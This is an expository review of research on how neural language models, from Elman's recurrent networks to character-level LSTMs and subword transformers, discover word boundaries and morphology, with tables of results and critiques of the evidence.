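Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, made up four words, "tupiro", "golabu", "bidaku" and "padoti". They ran the words together in random order, never using the same one twice in a row, which gives sequences like "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The uncertainty about the next letter is the entropy of its probability distribution:

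H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each letter that could come next. After "gola", only "b" can follow, so H is 0 bits. After "golabu", the next word is equally likely to be any of the other three, and each begins with a different letter, so H = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The uncertainty is zero inside every word and rises to 1.58 bits at its end.

This pattern appears only if the prediction uses enough of the preceding text. The table gives the uncertainty in bits after each letter of "golabu".

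| Context used | g | o | l | a | b | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter only | 0 | 2.11 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| Last three letters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

With one letter of context, the highest uncertainty comes after "go", because "o" also occurs in the middle of "padoti" and at the end of "tupiro". Three letters are enough for all four words. Two are enough except that "up" occurs both inside "tupiro" and wherever "padoti" follows a word ending in "u".

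A network therefore has to learn something about the words before their boundaries stand out, and learning the words lowers its training loss. The best possible model with one letter of context has an average loss of 1.27 bits per letter on this language, while a model that has learned the four words has a loss of 0.26 bits per letter, all of it on the first letters of words. The difference between first letters and later ones is less sharp in real English, because several letters can often follow in the middle of a word and some words are easy to guess from the ones before.

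### From successor counts to neural networks

The linguist Zellig Harris used a similar idea in 1955 to divide utterances into morphemes. At each point in an utterance, he counted how many different phonemes (the distinct speech sounds of a language) could come next, given the phonemes so far. In "He's clever", the count is 9 after the first phoneme and 14 after the second. It rises to 29 after "he", stays at 29 after "he's", then falls to 11 and 7 after the next two phonemes. The two high counts mark the ends of "he" and "'s".

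Harris counted which phonemes could occur but ignored how often they did. His method also made mistakes that any method of this kind is likely to make. In "The silo walls were up", the count peaks in the middle of "silo", because an utterance could begin with "The sigh". Counting backwards from the end gives a peak at the same place, because an utterance could end with "low walls were up".

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, looked for the same signal in a neural network. A program generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words and joined them into an unbroken stream of 4,963 letters. A recurrent network with 20 hidden units went through the stream ten times, predicting the next letter at each step. Its error was high on the first letter of a word and fell as more of the word arrived.

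Elman plotted the network's prediction error for a short stretch of text but didn't measure how well it matched the true word boundaries. He also noted that the error gives only graded evidence of a boundary, so the "y" in "they", for instance, is ambiguous, and two words that often occur together could look like one. He warned against treating the network as a model of how people learn words, because listeners also use the situation and the surrounding language to identify words.

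Six years later, Saffran and colleagues tested whether infants could use such a signal. They played two minutes of synthetic speech, without pauses or stress, to 24 eight-month-olds. The probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1 within a word and 1/3 across a boundary. Afterwards, the infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. Infants tend to listen longer to unfamiliar sounds, so they had learned something about the order of the syllables.

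A second experiment used four other words and a harder comparison. The infants heard either whole words or strings like "pigola", made from the end of "daropi" and the beginning of "golatu". Both had occurred in the stream, but the infants again listened longer to the strings that crossed a boundary (7.60 seconds, compared with 6.77 for whole words). Those strings were about a third as common as the words, so the infants may have responded to how often they had heard each string rather than to the probability of one syllable following another.

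In Elman's network, word boundaries show up as rises in prediction error, which the researcher calculates by comparing the network's predictions with the actual text. The error would rise at the start of a word even if nothing inside the network marked the boundary, so later researchers looked at the hidden states.

### A unit that peaks at word ends

In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) trained a small LSTM on the first 7 million characters of English Wikipedia, with the spaces left in. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control which information it keeps from one step to the next. Its single layer had 256 units, each holding one number of the hidden state.

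They ran the training text through the trained network and recorded the five contexts in which each unit was most active. About 40 units had interpretable patterns. One responded to closing punctuation, and another to the beginnings of words that are likely to end in "-ion". A third, which they called the word unit, often peaked at the last letter of a word. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

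Kementchedjhieva and Lopez conclude that the unit more likely signals the end of a familiar string, which may or may not be the end of a word, than predicts the next space. This network had trained on text with spaces, so it could have learned to predict them, but two observations count against that explanation of the unit. The unit didn't peak at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows, and across the whole training set its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the network gave to a space.

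The low correlation is good evidence of what the unit doesn't do, but the only evidence of what it does is the five strongest contexts and a plot of part of one sentence, with no score for how often the peaks fall on word ends. The spaces also make words much easier to discover, because each one gives the network an example of a complete word.

### Wikipedia without spaces

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, removed the spaces from English, German and Italian Wikipedia text and converted it to lower case. They kept the punctuation, arguing that it does a similar job to rhythm and intonation in speech. The training texts had 2.3 billion words in English, 819 million in German and 463 million in Italian. For each language, they trained an LSTM and a recurrent network without gates.

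The English LSTM trained without spaces had a loss of 1.62 bits per character, compared with 1.32 for one trained with them. Much of this difference arises because spaces are easy to predict and lower the average. If words average five letters, the total loss for a word and its space is about 7.9 bits at 1.32 bits per character, and the total for the letters alone is 8.1 bits at 1.62. By this estimate, removing the spaces made a word only slightly harder to predict overall.

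To look for boundary units, Hahn and Baroni took 10,000 positions from the training text, half of them at the last letter of a word, and calculated how strongly each unit's activation correlated with being at a word end. A few units stood out, the best with correlations of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian for the LSTMs, and 0.40 to 0.46 for the plain networks. In an early version of the analysis, they required a correlation of at least 0.70 and found no boundary units, so whether a network has one depends partly on the threshold.

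They then chose a threshold for the best unit in each network and counted any activation above it as a word end. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the whole hidden state. They fitted both the threshold and the probe on 1,000 characters of running text and tested them on a million more.

A detector could do well by recognising frequent words such as "the" and "of", which make up much of any text. So Hahn and Baroni also ran a stricter test in which half the positions were word ends and no word had appeared in the detector's training examples. These words had usually appeared in the network's own training data.

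| Language | Network | Running text, one unit (F1) | Running text, whole state (F1) | New words, one unit (accuracy) | New words, whole state (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | LSTM | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | LSTM | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| English | Plain | 65.6 | 90.5 | 65.9% | 76.8% |
| German | Plain | 70.4 | 85.0 | 67.0% | 75.8% |
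| Italian | Plain | 71.3 | 91.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% |

The two tests use different measures, so the drop in score from one to the other can't be interpreted directly. On running text, marking every letter as a word end would give an F1 of about 33 if words averaged five letters. A single LSTM unit scores far higher, within 7 points of the whole state. The plain networks also contain most of the information, but it is spread over more units.

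In German, one unit slightly outperforms the whole hidden state on new words. The whole state includes that unit, so it contains at least as much information. But a probe trained on about a thousand numbers with only 1,000 examples can pick up accidental patterns much more easily than a single threshold can.

### Errors at morphemes and fixed phrases

A network that reads from left to right can't always determine whether a word has ended. In the name "Buttrich", the English unit peaks after "but", and nothing up to that point shows that this is wrong. The same problem occurs in German with "Baum" (tree), which also begins "Baumwolle" (cotton). Without a tokeniser's look-ahead, even a perfect model of the language would miss some boundaries and mark some false ones.

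Other errors follow the structure of words. The English unit separates "co" from "produced", with a weaker peak after "pro". The German one divides "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe". The Italian one has no peak inside "in seguito a" (following), a fixed expression written as three words.

Hahn and Baroni examined the German errors more systematically, using the stricter test. Of the 30 boundaries that the unit most often missed, 24 were inside sequences of very common words, such as "bis zu" (up to) and "je nach" (depending on). Three were inside city names such as "Los Angeles". The other three followed "Bau" (building), where the unit treated the next word, "von" (of) or an article, as part of the noun.

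They also listed the strings of three or more letters that the unit wrongly cut out of the largest number of different words. These included six prefixes that are also words, such as "auf" and "nach", and seven nouns and similar words that form many compounds, such as "haupt" and "land". Another seven were suffixes, though not always in their standard form, such as "-chaft" instead of "-schaft". A few cuts made no linguistic sense, including "sie" (she) at the start of "sieben" (seven) and "kon" at the start of "kontakt".

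Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit follows linguistic boundaries at several levels, including the word. The lists support this, but they probably make the errors look more orderly than they are. An error reaches the top 30 on the second list by recurring in many different words, and strings that do this tend to be morphemes. Haphazard cuts, each in a different place, would be left out.

### Phonemes in 31 languages

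Both of these studies used recurrent networks, and Hahn and Baroni trained theirs on far more text than a child hears. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained transformers on much less, using transcripts of speech to and around children in 31 languages. They converted the transcripts to phonemes and removed the word boundaries, but kept a marker at the end of each utterance. The smallest models had two layers and trained on about 20,000 words, while the largest, for English only, had six layers and trained on about 5 million.

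Goriely and Buttery turned prediction into a method for cutting up the text. At each position they calculated four quantities:

- the entropy of the next phoneme
- the loss on the phoneme that actually came next
- that phoneme's rank in the model's list of guesses
- the probability that the utterance would end there

One rule places a boundary where a quantity peaks, another where it passes a threshold, and a third where it rises by more than a set amount. Each has weaknesses. Two peaks can't be next to each other, so the peak rule can't mark both sides of a word with only one phoneme, such as "I" in "can I help you". It also treats a tiny peak in the middle of "fingers" the same as a large one. Despite these problems, the peak rule worked best for English.

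The probability that the utterance would end was the most successful cue. It gave the best score in 17 of the 31 languages for the smallest models, 12 of 17 for the next size up and 8 of 11 for the third size. Utterances end only where words end, so a model that learns which sounds can come before the end of an utterance also learns something about how words end. Christiansen and colleagues had found the same effect in a recurrent network in 1998.

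Linear probes on the final layer also found word boundaries, and in every language they did significantly better on a trained model than on an untrained one. Accuracy improved as the training text grew from 20,000 to 180,000 words, but very little after that. Hahn and Baroni's English text was about 13,000 times longer, so a network evidently needs far less text than that to make boundaries detectable. The smaller models did have a somewhat easier task, because people use simpler language with children and the conversion to phonemes removes natural variation in pronunciation.

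The 50% baseline that Hahn and Baroni assumed for their stricter test, where half the positions were word ends, can be too low. When Goriely and Buttery ran the same kind of test on untrained networks, accuracy ranged from 51% in French to 68% in Italian. Four vowels end 84% of the Italian words in their data, so a probe that only identifies the current phoneme can often guess right. Italian spelling has much the same property, so the 75.5% that Hahn and Baroni report for their Italian unit is less impressive than its distance from 50% suggests.

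Word length distorts the other measure, F1. Words in this data average 2.4 phonemes in Cantonese and 6.2 in Quechua. Cutting after every phoneme would therefore give an F1 of about 59 in Cantonese but only about 28 in Quechua, excluding the ends of utterances. The untrained models scored 55 and 20 respectively. A score of 60 would be strong evidence that a model had learned to find word boundaries in Quechua, but almost no evidence of this in Cantonese, so F1 scores are only safe to compare within one language.

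### Marks that survive when the spaces go

The success of the utterance cue raises the question of whether punctuation helped Hahn and Baroni's networks find word boundaries, since their training text included commas and full stops. A punctuation mark normally follows a complete word. To predict one, a network has to learn which strings can be complete words, and a unit that helps predict commas would also tend to be active at word ends where no comma follows. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez compared their unit with the probability of a space, but Hahn and Baroni don't report a similar comparison between their boundary unit and the probability of a punctuation mark.

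If the unit predicts punctuation, it still detects word ends, and the networks still had to generalise from marked boundaries to unmarked ones. But they would have learned to detect word ends partly from examples of boundaries, which is easier than learning from the letters alone. Goriely and Buttery's models had the same kind of help from utterance markers. The entropy and loss cues from these models don't directly use the predicted probability of an ending, but the models were still trained with the markers.

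Markers for phrase breaks and for rising or falling intonation seem to help models with meaning as well. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, added them to phonemes written without spaces and trained transformers on the result. These models did best at grouping early vocabulary into categories such as animals and food, ahead of models trained on ordinary spelling. However, software estimated the markers from the written sentences, in which the words were already separate. A BPE tokeniser also grouped the phonemes, mostly into twos and threes, so these were not purely phoneme-level models.

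### Familiar sounds or known words

A network could find boundaries by learning which sounds usually begin and end words, without learning many particular words. In English, for example, "ng" can end a word but not begin one. A common test of word knowledge is whether a model gives a real word a higher probability than an invented one. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that character-level models do this easily while subword models have difficulty. The character-level models also learned words before grammar, whereas the subword models learned both together.

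The invented words determine how much such a test shows. Ku and Pierrehumbert found that in BabySLM, an existing test of this kind, the real word had the more typical sequence of sounds in 70.3% of the pairs. A model that had learned no words would score about 70% by always picking the more typical sequence. Ku and Pierrehumbert then built a new test of 4,129 pairs, including 2,000 designed so that the invented word sounded more typical than the real one. On those 2,000 pairs, all eight of their models scored close to chance or below it.

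They infer that scores on such tests mostly reflect familiar sound patterns. That is a fair warning about earlier results, but the new pairs may be too hard to show what a model has learned about words. Two of the eight models were trained on ordinary text with spaces, and they also failed. A model can have clear evidence of every word boundary and still give a low probability to a real word that sounds unusual.

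### What counts as a word

All these scores treat the spaces in written text as the correct word boundaries, though linguists don't agree that they are. Elman pointed out that English has no consistent line between a word like "apple", a compound like "apple pie" and a phrase like "Library of Congress". In some languages, a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. Spelling conventions also differ for the same kind of expression. "Hauptbahnhof" is one word in German, while its English equivalent, "main station", is two, so a boundary after "haupt" is scored as an error even though one after "main" would be correct.

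Goriely and Buttery add that written words may be the wrong standard for speech, because young children sometimes treat a common phrase as a single unit. When a network scores an F1 of 88, some of its errors may therefore be reasonable divisions that don't match the written words.

Researchers can also use this argument to excuse too many errors. If a cut inside a word counts as a morpheme boundary and a missing cut counts as a fixed phrase, almost any result will look like linguistic knowledge. Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance which morphemes and phrases they will accept, then counting the errors outside that list. Under any reasonable definition, "sie" is not a morpheme in "sieben" (seven), and "kontakt" (contact) does not share a morpheme "kon" with "konnte" (could).

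### Reading a boundary and using it

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, Hahn and Baroni, and Goriely and Buttery measured what the networks' activations or predictions correlate with. None of them changed an activation to test whether the networks use the boundaries.

A probe may be able to read word boundaries from the hidden state even if the network doesn't use them. This matters more here than for many probes, because good prediction is almost enough to make boundaries readable. The network calculates its next-letter probabilities from the hidden state. It has to spread them over many letters at the end of a word but can concentrate them on a few in the middle, so the state has to differ between the two positions. A probe could use that difference to detect boundaries even if the network had no separate representation of words.

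The errors fit this explanation. Many different letters can follow "haupt", because so many German compounds begin that way. After "los", at least in an encyclopedia, "angeles" is a good guess. A unit that tracked only uncertainty about the next letter would therefore mark a boundary after "haupt" but not after "los", as the German unit does. Cases where uncertainty and word boundaries do not coincide would be more informative. For example, if a unit still peaked at the end of a word when the next word was almost certain, it would be tracking more than uncertainty.

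Intervening on the boundary unit would be a stronger test. Suppose a network has read "thenew" and the text continues with "est". Researchers could raise the unit to its usual level at the end of a word and see whether the predictions shift from letters that continue "new" to letters that commonly begin words. They could also hold the unit at its average value throughout a text and check whether the loss rises mainly on the first letters of words. Both tests would need a control that changes other units by the same amount.

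Removing one unit might have little effect even if the network uses word boundaries. In Hahn and Baroni's English LSTM, the whole state predicts word ends with 90.0% accuracy on new words, compared with 77.5% for the best single unit, so other units must carry some of the information. To test whether the network uses boundaries, researchers would have to remove that information from all the units that carry it.

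Evidence on this point is currently better for tokenised models, where accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the letters of each word. Hahn and Baroni's networks pass several grammar tests that seem to require words, which shows that they combine letters into something useful, but not that the boundary unit is involved. A learner may not need to find boundaries at all. Goriely and Buttery cite a 2016 model by Baayen and colleagues that worked directly from overlapping groups of three phonemes, without dividing speech into words, and still made predictions consistent with how infants respond to language.

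## What character-level models learn about morphology and grammar

A network that marks a boundary after "agree" in "agreement" may have learned that "-ment" is a suffix, or it may only have recognised the word "agree". Words like "dislike" help distinguish these explanations, because "dis" is not a word. New words help too, because the network has to combine pieces it has never seen together.

About one word in 20 generated by Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's small English LSTM was not a real word. Some of these invented words follow the rules of English. "Breaked" and "indicatement" each add a suffix that verbs can take to a verb, although English uses "broke" and "indication". The network also removed endings, as in "therapie" and "applie", which drop the "s" from "therapies" and "applies" but keep the spelling change from "y" to "ie". Other invented words, such as "knwotator", resemble nothing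 in English. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez don't count the words in each group, so the examples show that the network can recombine morphemes but not how reliably it does so.

### Boundaries inside words

To measure this, they trained a probe to mark morpheme boundaries from the network's hidden states. The data was 2,275 words with known morphemes, each in up to 15 contexts from Wikipedia. The probe's F1 score for boundaries inside words was 53.3, but it varied greatly by boundary type.

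| Position | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word, where a word could end | drink+ing | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no word could end | dis+like | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| Actual end of a word | – | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The errors also suggest that the network relies on words. The probe split "antenna" into ant+enna, although "ant" was not among the morphemes in the probe's training data, so "ant" must have come from the network. The probe also found the boundary after "in" in "included" when the preceding text was "the English term propaganda", which the word "in" could follow, but missed that boundary in "intensely" after "the Himalayan regions of", which "in" could not follow.

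The model scores low on boundaries like dis+like partly because it reads left to right, and "dis" could also begin "distance". An earlier system that could use the later letters too reached an F1 of 86.5, although the whole system had also been trained for this task.

The probe correctly divided acquisit+ion even though "acquisit" is not a word. The suffix "-ion" is extremely common and often follows a complete word, as in act+ion. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think that the network learns such boundaries where they coincide with the end of a word and then extends them to other stems. If so, the network does learn some morphemes as units, but it relies on complete words to identify them at first.

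### Which suffixes can follow which words

In English, "-ment" attaches to verbs, "-hood" to nouns and "-ness" to adjectives. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez tested whether the network had learned these restrictions for 19 suffixes. They used words the network had invented, such as "cosmony" (noun), "underspire" (verb) and "nucleent" (adjective), so that it couldn't rely on combinations from its training text. They averaged the probability of each suffix separately over the invented nouns, verbs and adjectives.

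Eleven of the 19 suffixes were most probable after the right kind of word. Choosing at random among three kinds of word would get about six right. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez give the proportion as almost 70%, but 11 of 19 is 58%. The suffix "-ment" was more than twice as probable after verbs as after nouns or adjectives.

The result is weaker than it looks, because a probe on the same network classified the invented words as nouns or verbs. If the network assigns a high probability to "-ment" after "underspire", its hidden state may resemble a verb's for that reason. The test therefore shows that the network's predictions are consistent with each other, but not that it applied a rule to a word whose category it represented independently of those predictions.

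In one failure, the network gave "-ion" the highest probability after nouns, although it should follow verbs. In the training text, "-ion" occurred in 18,945 words, while the stems it attaches to occurred without it only about 9,755 times. Strings like "populat" therefore appeared mostly at the beginning of nouns. A second probe, for parts of speech, labelled "population" a noun throughout, whereas for "renewable" it changed from noun to verb at "renew" and then to adjective.

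### Nouns, verbs and plurals without spaces

Hahn and Baroni made the task harder by training on text without spaces. To test whether their networks distinguished nouns from verbs, they selected 500 of each in German, all ending in "-en", like "Westen" (west) and "stehen" (to stand), and 500 of each in Italian, all ending in "-re", like "autore" (author) and "dire" (to say). They trained a probe on only 20 words and tested it on the rest.

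For German plurals, they trained the probe on nouns that add "-n", "-s" or "-e". They then tested it on nouns that form the plural only by changing a vowel, such as "Apfel" and "Äpfel" (apple, apples). If the network represents "plural" separately from its spelling, the probe should do about equally well on both groups of nouns.

| Model | Noun or verb, German | Noun or verb, Italian | Plurals with the trained endings | Vowel-change plurals |
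|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level LSTM | 89.0% | 95.0% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| Plain character-level network | 82.0% | 91.9% | 65.4% | 56.7% |
| Spelling-only network | 65.1% | 82.8% | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Word-level LSTM, all words | 53.5% | 62.5% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| Word-level LSTM, known words only | 97.4% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 97.5% |

The spelling-only network had learned to reproduce single words and had never seen a sentence. In Italian, a probe could still reach 82.8% from letters alone, even when the endings match. The LSTM's 95.0% is about 12 points higher, so those points come from having learned how words are used.

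The word-level model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and Hahn and Baroni counted its answers on all other words as random guesses. Those other words made up 92.3% of the German nouns and verbs and 69.4% of the Italian ones. The model's 53.5% in German is almost exactly what so much guessing would produce, so it is little evidence of what the model knows. The character-level LSTM can process any word, which is an advantage with rare words, but the word-level model does better on the words in its vocabulary.

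The word-level model does better on plurals, even though it has to guess on about half the nouns. It has a separate vector for "Äpfel" (apples), so the spelling of the plural makes no difference to it. The character-level LSTM scored 60.8% on plurals like "Äpfel", which add no suffix, where guessing would give 50%. It generalised better to plurals with an unfamiliar suffix, such as "Lieder" (songs). It seems to have learned a partly general representation of plurals that depends heavily on the presence of a suffix.

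### Agreement across other words

Grammar often links words that are some distance apart. In the German phrase "der sehr rote Baum" (the very red tree), the article "der" has to match the gender of "Baum", and the words between them don't show that gender. Hahn and Baroni gave their networks the phrase with "der", "die" and "das", without spaces, and checked which version had the highest probability. A baseline that counted how often each article preceded the rest of the phrase in the training text fell to chance as soon as an adjective came between the article and the noun. The LSTM still did well. In a similar test of grammatical case, its accuracy stayed well above 80% with three intervening words, compared with 50% for guessing.

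Italian allows closer control, because "candidato" and "candidata" (a male and a female candidate) differ only in the last letter.

| Italian test | Character-level LSTM | Plain character-level network | Word-level LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun, gender | 93.1% | 79.2% | 97.4% |
| Article and adjective, gender | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Article and adjective, number | 99.0% | 84.5% | 100.0% |

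These tests compare probabilities, and each additional letter multiplies a phrase's probability by a number below 1, so a longer phrase tends to be less probable whatever its grammar. Hahn and Baroni therefore made the alternatives equally long in most of their tests. The exception was the test with the preposition "mit" (with), which requires "roten" rather than the shorter "rote". The LSTM still did slightly better than the word-level model on this test, even though the correct form was longer and the word-level model was tested only on adjectives it knew.

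A test of meaning gave a similar result. In an English test with five choices for a missing word, the LSTM chose correctly 59.0% of the time after training on novels from the same period as the test sentences, compared with 63.3% for the word-level model. The plain network scored 24.0%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

Agreement is good evidence that a network trained on text without spaces learns grammar, but not that it learns morphemes. "Candidato" and "candidata" each occurred at least 100 times in the training text, so the network could have learned the gender of each form separately, without connecting gender with the final vowel. The German plurals are a better test of morphemes, and the network did much worse on them.

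### Words against invented words

*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* found that character-level models distinguished real words from invented ones more easily than subword models. The test used 1,000 common and 1,000 rare English words, each paired with an invented word of the same length and similar syllables, such as "monding" for "sending". The models received each word after a single space, in a real sentence where it fits, or in an unrelated sentence. The table shows results for the largest models trained on the same 10 million words: a character-level model with 22 million parameters and a subword model with 30 million.

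| Setting | Character-level, common words | Character-level, rare words | Subword, common words | Subword, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single space | 99.0% | 93.3% | 83.6% | 68.6% |
| Sentence where the word fits | 99.8% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 81.1% |
| Unrelated sentence | 99.0% | 92.5% | 83.7% | 76.1% |

The paper concludes that subword models depend on context to recognise words, and that measuring surprisal in sentences, as is usual, hides this weakness. But the scoring may exaggerate the difference between subword and character-level models, because it uses the average surprisal per symbol. Suppose "sending" is one token with a surprisal of 12 bits, and "monding" is three tokens with 8, 7 and 3 bits. "Monding" is much less probable, at 18 bits in total, but its average is 6 bits, so the model fails the test. This can't happen to a character-level model, because the two words have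 the same number of letters.

A suitable context would reduce the problem by lowering the 12 bits for "sending", which matches the pattern in the table. Averaging might also explain why a subword version of GPT-2 scored below chance on common words, which are the most likely to be single tokens. It can't explain everything, because most of the other subword models still did better on common words than on rare ones. The paper also cites an earlier study, led by one of the same researchers, in which ordinary Llama models distinguished real words from invented ones almost perfectly.

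A character-level model can learn to recognise words without learning to use them grammatically. The smallest character-level model, with half a million parameters, recognised 97.6% of common words, but small character-level models never learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

### Rules or remembered examples

Subword models can form new words too, even though their tokens often don't match morphemes. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" and "manipulativeness". The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and compared the probabilities GPT-J gave the two possible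 nouns.

They then fitted two much simpler programs to the same training text. One extracts rules, while the other compares a new adjective with all the stored ones and bases its prediction on the most similar. For "-able" and "-ish", the two programs made the same predictions and matched GPT-J equally well. For "-ous", the analogy-based program matched GPT-J in 70.3% of cases, compared with 65.7% for the best version of the rule-based program. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, not a significant difference.

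For the invented word "pepulative", the rule-based program selected "-ity", the usual suffix after "-tive", while GPT-J selected "-ness". This is probably because of similar words in GPT-J's training text, such as "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity".

For every adjective ending, including the most regular, GPT-J was also more confident about nouns that occurred more than 100 times in its training text than about those that occurred ten times or fewer. A rule would treat frequent and rare words alike, so Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. This goes further than the evidence, because a network could store frequent nouns individually and still have a general pattern for new ones. GPT-J chose "-ness" for invented "-ish" adjectives 99.7% of the time.

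Their comparison with people is more persuasive. People rate rare words like "precancellation" as more familiar than rare words without recognisable parts, because they recognise the parts. GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than rare words without recognisable parts. On invented adjectives in "-ive", GPT-J agreed with the majority of 22 English speakers 63.2% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 44.0% of the time. An analogical program that counts each known word once, however often it occurs, reached 76.0%. The language models seem to give too much weight to how often they have seen particular words. The character-level LSTM made a similar mistake with "-ion" by following the frequency of particular strings, so access to the letters doesn't prevent this kind of error.

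### Tokens that cut across morphemes

A tokeniser that splits "books" into boo+ks hides both the noun and the plural ending. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) measured how often tokenisers cut words at morpheme boundaries. Llama 3's tokeniser cut at 45% of the boundaries they checked, and only 12% of its cuts fell on one. The second figure is needed because a tokeniser that split every word into letters would score 100% on the first measure. The 12% is probably too low, because their reference allows at most one prefix, one stem and one suffix per word, so a correct cut between two suffixes counts as an error.

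Arnett and colleagues then compared these alignment scores with the performance of five families of models on seven tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance, and better alignment went with slightly worse performance. Because the comparison is across languages that also differ in many other ways, it doesn't show how a better-aligned tokeniser would affect the same model. They list more than ten studies that report a benefit from making that change, and several that found none.

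Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed that models do worse on agglutinative languages than on fusional ones, as measured by perplexity (a measure of average loss per token in which lower is better). Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, build long words from many morphemes with one grammatical function each, while fusional languages, such as Spanish and Russian, tend to express several functions in one ending. Tokenisers split words at more of the boundaries between stem and suffix in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), and these scores had no significant relation to perplexity, even though misalignment between tokens and morphemes ought to matter most in agglutinative languages.

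Arnett and Bergen attribute most of the gap to the amount of training text. Some languages need more bytes to express the same content, so equal amounts of data can hold unequal amounts of information. When the training data compensated for this, average perplexity was still higher for agglutinative languages (143.6) than for fusional ones (132.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that such gaps become much smaller after correcting for how text is split and how much of it a model sees.

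Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that this analysis tests only one boundary per word. The Turkish word "arabaları" (the cars, as an object) consists of araba+lar+ı, but a tokeniser that produces araba+ları is scored as fully correct even though it merges two suffixes. Poelman et al. checked the other boundaries in 13 languages, using tokenisers built with Unigram, an alternative to BPE. In ten of the languages, the tokenisers split at a smaller share of the boundaries between suffixes than of those after the stem. The shares were 44% and 71% for Hungarian, and 20% and 37% for Finnish.

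A missed boundary between short suffixes may also do more damage, because a two-letter suffix is hard to identify when one of its letters is grouped with the neighbouring suffix. But neither group of languages had consistently better alignment when Poelman and colleagues counted every boundary. They also argue that perplexities from different tokenisers and texts aren't comparable, which would cast doubt on both the original gap and its disappearance.

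Some models adjust their own subwords as they train, with results that vary by language. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) reports that one such method produced the best-aligned tokens of those compared in Turkish and Malayalam, but did worse than fixed tokenisers in Hebrew. *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (Meyer and Buys, 2025) found that the learned subwords were less stable in isiXhosa, whose words contain many morphemes, than in English or Setswana.

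### Bytes and subwords on the same morphology

A byte-level model encodes morphology about as well as a subword model, which suggests that cutting across morphemes does no serious harm. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) compared mT5, a subword model, with ByT5, a byte-level model trained on the same text. Both learned to fill gaps in text rather than to predict what comes next. Probes for number, tense, gender and case in 17 languages averaged 82.6% for mT5 and 82.9% for ByT5. ByT5 reached this level in later layers, as expected if it must first assemble words.

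Individual languages show large differences in both directions that are lost in the averages. In Turkish, a language where tokenisers should cause the most trouble, the subword model mT5 scored 94.8% and ByT5 scored 83.7%. In Hindi, ByT5 led by 87.5% to 67.8%. The probe read only the hidden state at the last token or byte of each word. This may have put ByT5 at a disadvantage in Turkish, where a single byte position would have to hold the information from a long word.

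In *Breaking Character*, Keren, Avinari and colleagues (2022) trained character-level models for Hebrew, Turkish and Arabic and fine-tuned them on several tasks. The table gives the character-level model's score minus the best subword model's score, in points.

| Task | Hebrew | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gender, number and other features | +0.8 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
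| Names of people and places | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.0 |
| Answering questions about a text | −7.4 | −16.5 | −23.5 |

The models with access to letters did slightly better than the subword models on morphology and much worse on tasks that depend more on meaning. The subword models already existed and had been trained on different data, so the sizes of these differences aren't precise. But the subword models had little room to improve on morphology, where most of their scores were around 96%. They can use context and training examples to recover enough of the information missing from their tokens to label ordinary words.

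### Roots with vowels in between

Hebrew and Arabic raise a different problem, because many of their morphemes aren't continuous strings. The Arabic root k-t-b has to do with writing. Inserting different vowels gives "kataba" (he wrote) and "kātib" (writer), and another pattern gives "maktūb" (written). Cutting these words into pieces can't separate the root from the pattern. Arnett and colleagues left out both languages because too few of their words could be divided into a stem and affixes.

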